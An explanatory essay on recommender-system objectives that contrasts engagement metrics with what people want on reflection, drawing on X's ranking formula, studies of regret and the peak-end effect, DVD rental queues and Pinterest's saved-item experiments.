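# Recommendation objectives built on what people want on reflection

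## Why clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what people want

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from far more than anyone could look through. It might choose the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's front page, or the video that starts when the last one ends. Most of these systems learn from engagement, which means any action on an item that a platform records, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. They rank highest the items they predict will get the most engagement. A smaller body of work tries to rank items by reflective interest instead, meaning what a person wants to have watched or read when judging calmly, before or after the moment of choice.

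A person might save a long documentary on Sunday to watch later, then open the same app on Monday evening and watch short clips for an hour. The platform records both choices, but an hour of thirty-second clips leaves about 120 viewing records and the documentary leaves one save, so a recommender that goes by count would favor clips. That may be right. Monday may have been a hard day when an hour of clips was exactly right, and the documentary may have been more appealing as an idea than as two hours of television. But if the person goes to bed annoyed at having lost the evening, showing more clips on Tuesday is the wrong response, and the platform can't distinguish these cases from the viewing records.

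### How a platform ranks a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 release assembles the "For You" feed. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts match the user's past interests. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe. For each remaining candidate, a machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to take each of a set of actions. The system description that X (2026) published in May lists fifteen such actions, from liking and replying to muting, blocking and reporting the author. Bookmarking a post is not on the list. The software then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the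 posts by the total, called the ranking score.

The weights X published in August 2026 included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. With only those three terms, the formula is:

Ranking score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 5 × P(reply)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funny clip has a 30% chance of a like, 5% of a repost and 1% of a reply. Its score is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25. A long post about housing policy has chances of 6%, 2% and 3% for the same actions, so it scores 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.20. The clip ranks higher, even though the user is three times as likely to reply to the housing post and a reply carries ten times the weight of a like.

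The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not tallies of what other people have done, so they don't mean that one reply is worth ten likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a company blog's reading of the August code, explains that rare actions also need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the sum. The full sum also includes viewing time, at 0.004 per predicted second. All these numbers become outdated quickly. By December the weight on a like was 0.708, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's commentary on the code.

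When a post's score is a weighted sum of predicted actions, the summing matters as much as the weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that a sum lets any predicted action make up for the lack of any other, so a post can rise on quick reactions alone. They class likes and reposts as fast, since each takes one click, and replies and quotes as slow, since each takes reading and writing. The mix of reactions differs between kinds of content. Among posts from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility sites.

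Effort is only a rough stand-in for reflection, because people also write replies when they are furious. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 715 X users fill in a standard survey of 19 personal values, then compared each user's For You feed with the feed of accounts that user followed. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to be boosted into For You than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers' explanation is that people engage with what angers them as well as with what they agree with, and the ranking then shows them more of both. A clash with someone's general values doesn't prove that the person would rather not have seen the post, since many people want to know what the other side thinks, but it makes a reply hard to read as approval.

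### What a choice reveals

Ranking by engagement rests on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. This is a good default because people have to give something up to make a choice but not to state a preference, and a platform can observe millions of choices without surveying anyone. The assumption is harder to defend when the same person, with the same tastes, chooses differently depending on when the choice comes.

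Present bias is the best-known reason people choose things they later wish they hadn't. It means giving extra weight to immediate rewards, so that choices for now differ from choices for later. Suppose a person can watch clips, which give 6 units of satisfaction while they play, or a documentary, which gives 10, all of it afterwards. The person counts any reward that isn't immediate at half its value. On Sunday, when the person chooses what to watch on Monday, both rewards are in the future. The clips count as 3 and the documentary as 5, so the person saves the documentary. On Monday evening the clips are immediate and count as 6, while the documentary still counts as 5, so the person watches the clips and by Tuesday regrets it.

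Psychologists describe the same conflict as between "want" options, which appeal at the moment of choice, and "should" options, which the person endorses when the choice is not immediate. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found it among customers of an online DVD rental service, who kept "should" films longer than "want" films before returning them. An item's enrichment is the value a person gets from it, and its temptation is its immediate pull apart from that value. A gripping documentary can have plenty of both, so the labels can mislead if they suggest that every item is either a treat or a duty.

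Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that relying on revealed preference misleads a platform even when the people running it care only about their users' welfare. They model each user as having an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals, and a forward-looking self, whose preferences they treat as the person's actual preferences. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. A longer session can mean that the content got better or that impulse now controls more of the decisions, and session length alone doesn't show which. In the second case, engagement rises while value to the user falls, sometimes until the user quits. This result is theoretical and depends on giving priority to the forward-looking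 self. Someone who thinks the impulsive self has an equal claim will find less wrong with content that appeals to impulse.

Platforms have known for years that clicks are misleading, and their usual remedy is viewing time. In 2012 YouTube moved from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention (whether users keep coming back) rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. X is also moving toward viewing time. In October 2026 Elon Musk said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

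Measuring viewing time helps with misleading headlines, because people who click on them tend to leave quickly and the short visit counts against the item. It doesn't help when someone spends an hour watching clips and regrets the time. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which generalizes the two-selves model, has the reflective self decide whether to start an item and the impulsive self decide how long to stay. If people behave this way, viewing time is worse evidence than clicks of what they want on reflection. This division is an assumption, and it fits autoplay badly because autoplay starts items without any decision. Still, the model shows that the value of a recorded act as evidence depends heavily on which self controlled it.

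The tilt toward impulse may also persist as prediction improves. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more consistent across users. A system trained for predictive accuracy will therefore rely on them. It then shows people more of what provokes these reactions, which become the next round of training data. Lerman bases this argument on existing research rather than a new experiment, but it fits the count of 120 clips against one save.

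### The proposal to ask people

In recommender research, the discussion starts with a short conference paper by Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016). *Behaviorism is Not Enough* objected that the field relied on what users do and ignored what they say whenever the two disagreed. One of its examples is a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix observed that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a customer who was getting value from one who was addicted.

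Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two possible explanations when someone says one thing and does another. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case following the behaviour works well. Or the person may be unhappy with the behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it entrench a habit they would like to break. Ekstrand and Willemsen proposed giving users a say at every stage, including the design of the application, the choice of algorithm, daily recommendations and evaluation. Their suggestions ranged from modest ones, such as a "must read" flag for friends whose every post a user wants to see, to ambitious ones, such as recommenders that help people change their diet or energy use.

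Ekstrand and Willemsen conceded that behaviour is usually a better input than explicit feedback. Xavier Amatriain, writing from experience at Netflix and elsewhere, had judged it better "almost always", and they were interested in the exceptions. The concession may be too generous. If "better" means that people respond more to the resulting recommendations, the test itself measures behaviour and so favours systems built on it. But Ekstrand and Willemsen had little evidence of their own. Apart from one news recommender that did better by using readers' explicit subscriptions, they mostly described systems that nobody had yet built.

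### Four places for an objective

A company that agrees to pursue what people want on reflection still has to decide where in the organisation the new objective goes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can "maximize" something, and a platform can use a measure at one level without using it at the others.

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
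| Company goal | What a team or the whole company aims for | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking items |
| Holdout goal | Whether a team's changes worked over 6 to 12 months, judged against a holdout (a random group of users kept off the changes) | Change in active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release a feature, after an experiment of 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
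| Ranking score | Which item one user sees first | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A company could survey its users every quarter and report their satisfaction as a company goal, but the feed would stay the same if the ranking score didn't change. Or engineers could add a weight for saved items to the ranking score, and the company could then reject the change because clicks fell in the first two weeks of a launch test.

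A change that increases engagement in the short term can reduce it in the long term. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality terms, the parts of the score that push down things like clickbait. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, with views up by about 0.4%, so a two-week test would have favoured this feed. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

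Retention is probably better evidence of what people want on reflection than clicks are, since opening an app is more of a decision than watching one more clip. But retention is still a measure of behaviour, and people return out of habit as well as satisfaction. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement Netflix's recommender adds, but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare because the mechanisms behind the extra viewing could have different implications for welfare.

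### What to ask of any replacement

Saved items, surveys, stated goals and feeds that users design themselves could all replace or supplement clicks. Each can be judged by whether it separates reflection from impulse, how many users and items it covers, and who can game it.

How separate a signal is from temptation depends mostly on when and how a person gives it. Sunday's save looks informative because the person wasn't facing Monday's temptation when they made it. A save made in half a second while scrolling may be as impulsive as a like.

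Clicks are hard to beat for coverage because nearly everyone produces them on nearly everything they see. Few people change the settings that control their feed, so a platform that learns from those settings learns mainly about those people. Platforms typically show surveys about individual items to a random sample, which avoids the skew toward heavy users, but the sample covers only a small fraction of users and views, so the remaining responses have to be predicted with a model.

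The question about gaming comes from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gaming here means raising a signal without raising the reflective interest it stands for, which can happen without bad faith.

The most visible gaming comes from creators, who benefit from writing posts to attract replies once replies carry a large weight. X's code now includes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick found that, according to X's description in the December release, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. He could not confirm that the penalty was live, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

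What users save or say they want may reflect who they would like to be. Someone might save a documentary for this reason and sincerely say in a survey that they want more documentaries. A feed that took all such answers at face value could fill up with worthy items that the user scrolls past and, on reflection, doesn't miss.

Platforms game measures by picking ones that suit them, such as a survey question that most people answer favorably or a definition of "quality" that rises with viewing time. Outsiders have little chance of catching this, even at X. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where X's running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from its release, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

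## Judgments made before, during and after viewing

A person who saves a documentary for Monday evening on Sunday, watches clips instead and regrets it on Tuesday has judged the same evening three times. A designer who wants to rank by reflective interest has to decide which judgment to trust. On Sunday the person is calm but doesn't know how tired they will be on Monday. On Monday they know how they feel, but having the clips in front of them could sway their judgment. By Tuesday they know the consequences of the evening but have to judge it from memory.

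### Choosing for later

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) studied how people choose films to watch the same day or later. They defined a "vice" as a choice with a small reward now and a large drawback later, and a "virtue" as one with a small drawback now and a large reward later. A reader's letter in Crooked Timber's *More on Netflix* (2004) gives *Armageddon* and *The Mask* as examples of vice films and *Schindler's List* as a virtue. Participants who chose all their films at once, mostly for later days, picked more virtues than those who chose each film on the day they would watch it.

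This looks like present bias, and the experimenters cited both the pull of immediate rewards and a "diversification heuristic", the habit of seeking variety when choosing several things together. Someone who has already picked two comedies may add *Schindler's List* for variety. So a batch of films chosen on Sunday can look more high-minded than what the person would, on reflection, want to watch on any one evening. A cleaner test compares one film chosen for tonight with one film chosen for next week.

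Katherine Milkman (2009) and her co-authors studied the question outside the laboratory, using four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company whose customers held on to "should" films longer. Customers rented films to watch later but decided what to watch in the moment, so the delay was part of ordinary life. Hunt Stilwell, who wrote the letter to Crooked Timber, recognized the film experiment in his own use of Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail service, and had cancelled it as a result. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that a recommender could lose customers by giving them exactly what they planned to watch.

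Calling *The Mask* a "vice" also assumes too much. It's hard to see what large, delayed harm comes from watching it, other than losing the chance to spend those two hours on a better film.

### Experienced and remembered utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad an episode feels while it lasts, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad it seems looking back. The simplest measure of experienced utility adds up the moments. If u(t) is how the person feels at time t, and the episode lasts until time T, then:

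Experienced utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

On this measure, extra pleasant minutes always make an episode better. Remembered utility doesn't behave this way. People tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its last one, which psychologists call the peak-end effect. A rough version is:

Remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2

Suppose someone rates the minutes of a three-minute video 5, 5 and 8. The total is 18, and the peak-end average, which is the mean of the highest and last ratings, is 8. Adding three more minutes, each rated a still-pleasant 4, raises the total to 30 but lowers the peak-end average to 6, so the longer video gives more enjoyment overall but leaves a worse memory.

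Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, found this pattern with film clips. They showed 32 students six pleasant clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip came in a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one of the two. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

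For the pleasant clips, the sum of peak and end feeling had an average correlation of 0.78 with the overall rating. The correlation for length was 0.13, and it fell to 0.06 after controlling for peak and end. A 29-second clip of waves breaking on a beach scored 51 on average, while the 100-second version scored 45, even though the average feeling stayed positive throughout. The students did notice the difference in length, since they estimated that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

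Fredrickson and Kahneman used very short clips without plots so that the content would stay constant. In a film with a plot, a bad ending can spoil what came before, so it can be reasonable to rate the whole film lower because of it. A feed of short clips is more like the plotless clips in the study, and it has no ending. People often stop when the clips get dull or when they notice the time. If the peak-end effect carries over to feeds, people will remember a session of clips as worse than it was, and a film that builds to a good ending as better than it was. Retrospective ratings would then favor films over feeds for a reason that has little to do with enrichment.

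### What people regret

Most of the direct evidence on judgments made after viewing comes from small studies that follow people's phone use for a week. *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combined usage logs, surveys during the day and later interviews with 29 Android users of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. The users decided whether they regretted something by comparing what they got from it with what else they could have done. They regretted three kinds of use: checking the feed of followed accounts out of habit when it had nothing new left, getting sidetracked by recommendations placed next to a feature they had come to use, and watching "just a bit more" of a stream of short videos.

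Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, asked 17 Android users why they were opening an app as they opened it, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 pm each day, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated how much they regretted each recorded session, 3,946 in all. The researchers waited until evening partly to avoid interrupting people and partly because regret involves comparing alternatives, which may take time. Participants most regretted opening an app with no specific goal, more than deliberately opening one to browse social media. Within social media apps, they regretted recommended content and comments most, and messaging and searching least.

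Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, prompted 21 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate their regret from 1 to 7 as soon as they closed a social media app. Average regret across 1,445 sessions was 3.46. It was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61), and lowest for LinkedIn (1.70).

How much longer people stayed than they had intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as how long they stayed overall, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. With both in the same model, the coefficients were 0.72 and 0.18. These figures probably overstate the role of intention, because participants reported their intentions only after the session, in the same survey as their regret. Someone who regrets a session may misremember having planned a shorter one. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about intentions first, and they too found more regret when people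 had no purpose in mind.

The share of use that people regret is harder to estimate. Ahmed and colleagues classed 34% of sessions as regretful, but this only means that people rated those sessions above their own median for regret. Someone who rated every session 6 would contribute no regretful sessions, while someone who alternated between 1 and 2 would contribute many. The average raw rating was slightly below the midpoint of the scale, and the most common rating was the midpoint. Ahmed and colleagues also cite Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals, but people can put off a goal without regretting it.

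Regret may also depend more on when a person watched a video than on the video itself. In the two-selves model, Kleinberg and colleagues subtract from an item's value the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. A clip worth 3 is a net gain of 2 when the alternative is staring at a bus stop, worth 1, but a net loss of 2 at midnight, when sleep is worth 5. Ahmed and colleagues found more regret after night sessions, even allowing for their greater length. A recommender that marked down every clip watched at midnight would wrongly attribute the effect of the hour to the clips.

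### Why ask afterwards, and what can go wrong

After viewing, the person has seen the item, which they had not when planning on Sunday, and is no longer tempted by it. They also know what watching it kept them from doing. This is a strong case for making retrospective judgment the main standard, and it doesn't require the person to remember every minute. They may misremember how pleasant an hour was but still remember correctly that they missed the last train.

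Guilt is a more serious problem than memory. Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues, in *Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology* (2026), interviewed 150 people in six European countries about their free time. The interviewers had no questions about guilt or regret, so people who mentioned either did so unprompted. Much of the digital use they regretted had been pleasant, and few described serious harm. They objected that it was unproductive, passive or less real than offline life, and often compared it unfavorably with reading a book. One British woman said she really enjoyed scrolling through TikTok, then added that people say it is bad for mental health and that she was supposed to be sleeping.

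Some of that regret is sound, since she may well have needed the sleep. But interviewees also worried about harms they had heard about but hadn't noticed in themselves, and they felt less guilty about the same kind of scrolling when they had "earned" it by working first. A feed trained on such answers would be trained partly on whether people had worked beforehand. Interviews can't show how much regret is of this kind, but they give a good reason not to treat every regretted hour as evidence of a bad recommendation.

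Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, biases answers in the same direction. Schoetensack and colleagues noticed that interviewees treated criticism of their own screen time as a sign of insight, and that liking it could be seen as a failure to recognize its true nature. This makes "I wasted an hour" the more respectable answer. An anonymous survey in an app should reduce the pressure to impress an interviewer, though people can also want to look good to themselves.

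Answers can also change with the delay, though the evidence is thin. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, how long people took to answer within the first hour had almost no relation to their regret (a correlation of −0.01). But people chose when to answer, and the study excluded answers given after an hour, so the results don't show whether asking the next morning would make a difference.

A second experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman suggests that whether people judge something while watching may matter too. Ninety-six students ranked the clips at the end of a session. Half knew about the ranking before they started, and the others learned of it only afterwards and ranked from memory. On an eight-point scale where higher meant more pleasant, the short clip of a puppy averaged 3.7 in the forewarned group and 5.0 in the memory group, while the short clip of waves averaged 4.6 in the forewarned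 group and 3.4 in the memory group. So a survey shown straight after a video may shape what the person thinks of it the next day, and a platform that wants to compare delays should ask different people at each delay.

The kind of regret people feel may change over much longer periods. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research by Gilovich and Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. A survey the same evening is good at detecting regret about an hour spent watching clips, but it can't detect regret about a documentary the person never saw, because a platform asks only about items it showed.

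Low regret isn't proof of value either. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, the correlation between regret and how meaningful people found a session was only −0.18. A feed could avoid regret by showing short, forgettable things.

### The case for enjoyment

Someone could accept all of this and still object to treating Tuesday's judgment as final. They could argue that pleasure is part of welfare whether or not the person later approves of it. If a person laughed for an hour on Monday, that hour was good for them, and thirty seconds of disapproval on Tuesday doesn't cancel it. On this view, a designer who ignores that pleasure is favoring the person's survey answers over their experience while watching.

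The objection is right about harmless leisure. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who favor the forward-looking self's preferences, warn against assuming that everything with impulsive appeal lowers welfare. But people care about more than how each minute feels. They can be glad they watched a harrowing film, and in one experiment on ideal preferences, readers enjoyed an article less but judged their time better spent. Both experiences would count as failures if welfare were measured only by adding up pleasant moments.

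A platform also can't infer that people enjoyed a video from the fact that they kept watching. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. They found that people often continue with a recommended item after realizing they don't want it, which they call tolerance. When a video platform with millions of users stopped treating signs of tolerance as ordinary interest, the share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. Higher retention doesn't prove that people were happier, but the surveys show that viewing time can misrepresent what people want even while they are watching.

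### Choosing a standard and a delay

A sensible default is to rank items by what people say afterwards, but to mark down something they enjoyed and later regretted only if they also hadn't meant to watch it. This avoids penalizing clips that someone planned to spend an hour on and enjoyed, just because they later felt they ought to have read a book. The rule will miss some bad choices, since people can plan an evening that turns out badly. If an item causes obvious harm, such as lost sleep or money, the later judgment should count even if the person had planned to watch.

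How long a platform waits before asking people to rate an item should depend on when the item's benefits and harms appear. A misleading headline disappoints within seconds, so the platform can ask at once. The effects of watching until 2 am appear the next morning. A video on fixing a bicycle becomes useful when the person next has a puncture, perhaps weeks later, and by then the platform needs to show the video again so that the person knows what they are rating. No study covered here establishes the best delay for each kind of item, so a platform should vary the delay at random for some users and see whether their ratings change.

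Whoever collects the ratings should also set the delay between viewing and rating before seeing the results. Otherwise a company can game the measure by picking the delay that makes its feed look best, perhaps the moment just after a funny clip. Creators could game it too. If people remember endings best, a video with a strong last ten seconds could earn a better rating than its other ten minutes deserve.

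When the three judgments disagree, the pattern is itself useful, because different patterns call for different fixes:

| Wanted it beforehand | Enjoyed it | Glad afterwards | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Temptation, or a bad time for it | Show less of it, starting with the hours when people regret it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Guilt, or a session that ran on too long | Ask which; add a stopping point before marking down the item |
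| Yes | No | No | An aspiration that doesn't suit the person | Stop bringing it back |
| Yes | No | Yes | Enrichment that takes effort | Keep it, and offer it when the person has time |
| No | Yes | Yes | A good discovery | Show more like it |
| No | No | No | Tolerance | Stop counting the viewing time as interest |

Judgments made before, during and after viewing are starting guesses about what a person wants on reflection. A plan made on Sunday about what to watch and regret on Tuesday about what was watched can both come from the same idea of what a cultivated person watches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Asking what the person would rather have done can help. "Slept" points to something they actually gave up, whereas "something more productive" may only be guilt.

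Few people would put up with questions before, during and after everything they watch. A platform could question a small random panel at all three points and learn which patterns of answers are common for different kinds of items and times of day. It would have to infer everyone else's pattern from their behavior.

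## Watchlists, queues and saved items

The case for building a ranking on saved items is that people choose them for later. When someone saves a documentary on Sunday to watch on Monday evening, present bias should affect that choice less than it affects a click. Platforms also already have the records, because users save things for their own purposes.

However, the argument depends on saving being a real choice. Picking the documentary for Monday evening means giving up the clips, but a viewer with a save button can save both, along with many other items. Saving without a limit is therefore closer to stating a preference than to making a choice. DVD rental by post is a better test because customers could have only a few discs at a time.

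### What DVD renters did with their queues

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) analyzed records for 4,474 Quickflix customers, who rented 101,545 DVDs between March and June 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three DVDs at home for as long as they liked, so an unwatched documentary took up a third of their allowance. Each customer kept an ordered queue of films, and Quickflix posted the next one when a DVD came back.

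The researchers placed films on a scale from "want" to "should" using ratings from 145 American volunteers, who each scored 60 films from 1 to 7 on both qualities. A film's position was its should score minus its want score. Quickflix stocked 500 of the rated films, and the researchers used those films' genres, ages, classifications and other attributes to estimate scores for all 17,258 titles in its database. The strongest "should" film was *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning Australian war documentary from 1942, and the strongest "want" film was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film. The attributes explained 44% of the variation in the volunteers' average scores, so any one film's position is a rough estimate.

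The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation toward the "should" end of the scale. Customers kept films for 12 days on average, so that is about six hours. The difference was larger between films near opposite ends of the scale. For example, the model predicts that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 1.5 days longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

The second test measured how often customers returned two films in the opposite order from the one in which they had rented them, using 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other. This happened in 13.3% of pairs when the first film was more of a should than the second, and in 11.3% when it was more of a want. The gap narrowed to 1.3 percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences between customers and in film length. The true effect may be somewhat larger, since some customers had already watched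 the first film when the second arrived and so could not swap them.

These effects were small and far from universal. Among the 3,915 customers with enough rentals to analyze separately, 55% tended to keep should films longer, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Volunteers rated documentaries as shoulds more strongly than any other genre, but once the researchers separated out the films' attributes, customers didn't keep documentaries reliably longer. They did keep foreign films about 5% longer, but that may be because people put off reading subtitles when tired, rather than because they put off self-improvement.

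Milkman and colleagues tested two other explanations for why customers kept should films longer. The first is that people like these films more and keep them to rewatch or lend. But customers rented should films less often than want films, and the effect on holding time grew by more than 30% when the researchers looked only at the 200 most popular titles. The second is that customers sensibly keep a serious film at hand for the rare evening that suits it. Experience shouldn't weaken a sensible habit, but the 2% effect fell to about 1.3% for customers with one standard deviation more past rentals. These customers hadn't stopped renting should films, so the researchers concluded that they had learned to put off watching them less. However, the records show only when DVDs came back, so some customers may have learned to return them unwatched.

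The researchers also asked 121 people with experience of renting DVDs why they had returned a should film and a want film out of order. Nearly two-thirds said the want film was more appealing when the time came to choose, and 31% said they were saving the should film for the right mood. Only 4% said they had kept the should film longer because they liked it so much.

The small effects are fairly encouraging for recommenders, because they mean people mostly followed the order they had planned. But the study compares films only with other films the same customer had chosen, so it can't show how often customers watched television instead of any of their three DVDs. On a phone, a saved documentary competes with an endless supply of clips that nobody put in a queue, so people are probably more tempted to depart from their plans than the Quickflix figures suggest.

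### Saves that people return to

On Pinterest, people save images and links, called Pins, to personal boards. Saving is free and not limited to a few items. In MediaPost's *The Power of Pinterest's 'Joy Revolution'*, Malik Ducard, the company's content officer, said people make 1.5 billion saves a week and described the saved items as things they want to come back to.

Mostly they don't come back soon. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, found that openings of saved Pins within seven days came to about 9% of saves. The authors work at Pinterest, and they studied Related Pins, the suggestions that appear below a Pin someone has opened, which account for around half of the site's traffic. They changed the ranking there to favor Pins that a user would both save and revisit. The system works in four steps:

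1. The software records each save and then watches the user's own boards for visits to the same Pin.
2. It labels the save as revisited if the user taps the Pin open within seven days, or merely scrolls past it on their own boards the same day.
3. The ranking model, which already predicted taps, saves and visits to outside websites, learns to predict "saved and revisited" as well.
4. The new prediction gets its own weight and joins the others in the ranking score.

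The part of the score that concerns saving is then:

Score = w₁ × P(save) + w₂ × P(save and revisit)

The probability that someone saves a Pin and revisits it equals the chance of a save multiplied by the chance of a revisit given a save. For example, people might save Pin A often but rarely go back to it, while fewer people save Pin B but a larger share of them return.

| | P(save) | P(revisit, given a save) | P(save and revisit) | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 1.27 |
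|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin A | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.104 |
| Pin B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.075 |

A ranks above B when only saves count, but a weight of 10 on saving and revisiting puts B first. The last column uses the ratio that Pinterest's engineers chose from the values they tried, because it gave the best gain without making other predictions worse. A still ranks first at that ratio, and B would need a weight of about 4.4 to match it. So for Pins like these, Pinterest's new term would mainly affect the order of Pins whose scores are already close.

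The label is also loose, because it counts a saved Pin as revisited even when the user only scrolls past it. Users scrolled past the Pin again on the same day for 25.8% of saves, nearly three times the share they opened within a week. Jiang and colleagues accept that such views include incidental scrolling, but they kept them because openings are scarce. The model therefore learns partly which Pins people deliberately return to, and partly which Pins people save just before looking at their boards for another reason.

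Pinterest tested the change on about 24 million users, half of them in a control group, from April 29 to June 26, 2025. The number of active users rose by 0.1%, and total time on the site rose by 0.39%. Openings of saved Pins within seven days rose by 1.18% per user, but saves also rose by 0.94%, so most of the extra openings came from people saving more. Openings per save rose by only about 0.24%, which would take a rate of 9% to roughly 9.02%.

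A 0.1% gain in active users is worthwhile at Pinterest's size, and the company put the system into use. The engineers said explicitly that they wanted retention. They favored openings over scroll-pasts, and early revisits over late ones, because these behaviors were associated with more activity over the following month. They acknowledged, however, that active users may simply come back sooner. The test didn't measure whether users were better off or ask them whether a revisit was worthwhile.

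A deeper problem with requiring a revisit is that people choose whether to open a saved item in the moment. A score that rewards only saves with a revisit lets that choice override the plan they made when they saved the item, so some of the present bias that saving was supposed to remove can return. This may be less of a problem for Pinterest, because opening one's own board takes some intention and the saved items there don't compete directly with a feed of new ones. People probably judge better when they open a board than in the middle of a scrolling session, though worse than when they are calmly planning ahead.

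The change also affected what people saw. Pinterest users save a lot of material on crafts, parenting and health, but return to it less often than to other material. In the test, saves rose most in topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, where revisits were already more likely, and fell in finance, health and quotations. This may be an improvement if people were saving health tips out of guilt. But a person may need to read a health tip only once, and counting returns favors things people enjoy looking at repeatedly, such as pictures of beautiful houses, whatever their value.

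A seven-day cutoff is also short. Of the openings that Pinterest counted in the first week, 18% for health and 19% for event planning came on days three to six, compared with 11% for finance. The cutoff probably misses more openings for topics that people return to more slowly. Pocket, an app for saving articles to read later, found that a 4,500-word BuzzFeed history of the video game *Pong* took 35 days to reach 80% of its openings in the app, compared with 10 days on the open web. If Pinterest's rule applied to articles like this one, it would count many readers who were going to return as having lost interest.

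### What an unopened save means

In *My save to read it later habits, visualized as an infographic*, Pocket's founder, Nate Weiner, told technology writer Om Malik that people opened close to half of the items they saved, with the share ranging from 10% to 70% depending on the source. Malik then asked for his own data and learned that he opened 31% of the articles he saved.

Malik usually skimmed an article or read it in full before saving it, and he saved it because he might want to refer to it in his own writing. Many articles in the unopened 69% had therefore already been useful to him, so saving them wasn't just wishful thinking. According to Weiner, most Pocket users saved things they hadn't looked at. Some of those items went stale, and others had a good headline but little substance. A ranking system that uses only "saved, not opened" would treat these items the same as the articles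 Malik had already read.

Some unopened saves are just clutter. *Of course we share! Testing Assumptions about Social Tagging Systems* (2014) found that users of a social bookmarking site went back to only about half of the publications they saved, whereas an older study found that people revisited 96% of their browser bookmarks within a year. One explanation is that people save more when saving takes less effort. The comparison is loose, since academic publications and favorite websites have different uses, but it fits the difference between Quickflix's three places and an unlimited list.

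Saving can also be satisfying in itself. For *Why Do “Digital Hamsters” Hoard but Never Consume?*, Zhang, Li and Hao (2025) interviewed 35 young people in China about collecting digital material they seldom use. The paper describes them as under heavy pressure from study and work, and reports that saving reassures them and gives them a sense of control, while the collection becomes part of their identity. Someone like this benefits at the moment of saving. A reader who commented on Malik's article similarly called saving a "dopamine hit for the intellectually curious".

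If saving something gives an immediate reward, it is partly a choice for the present. A person may save a documentary because doing so makes them feel well informed at that moment. This possibility undermines the argument from present bias more than ordinary clutter does.

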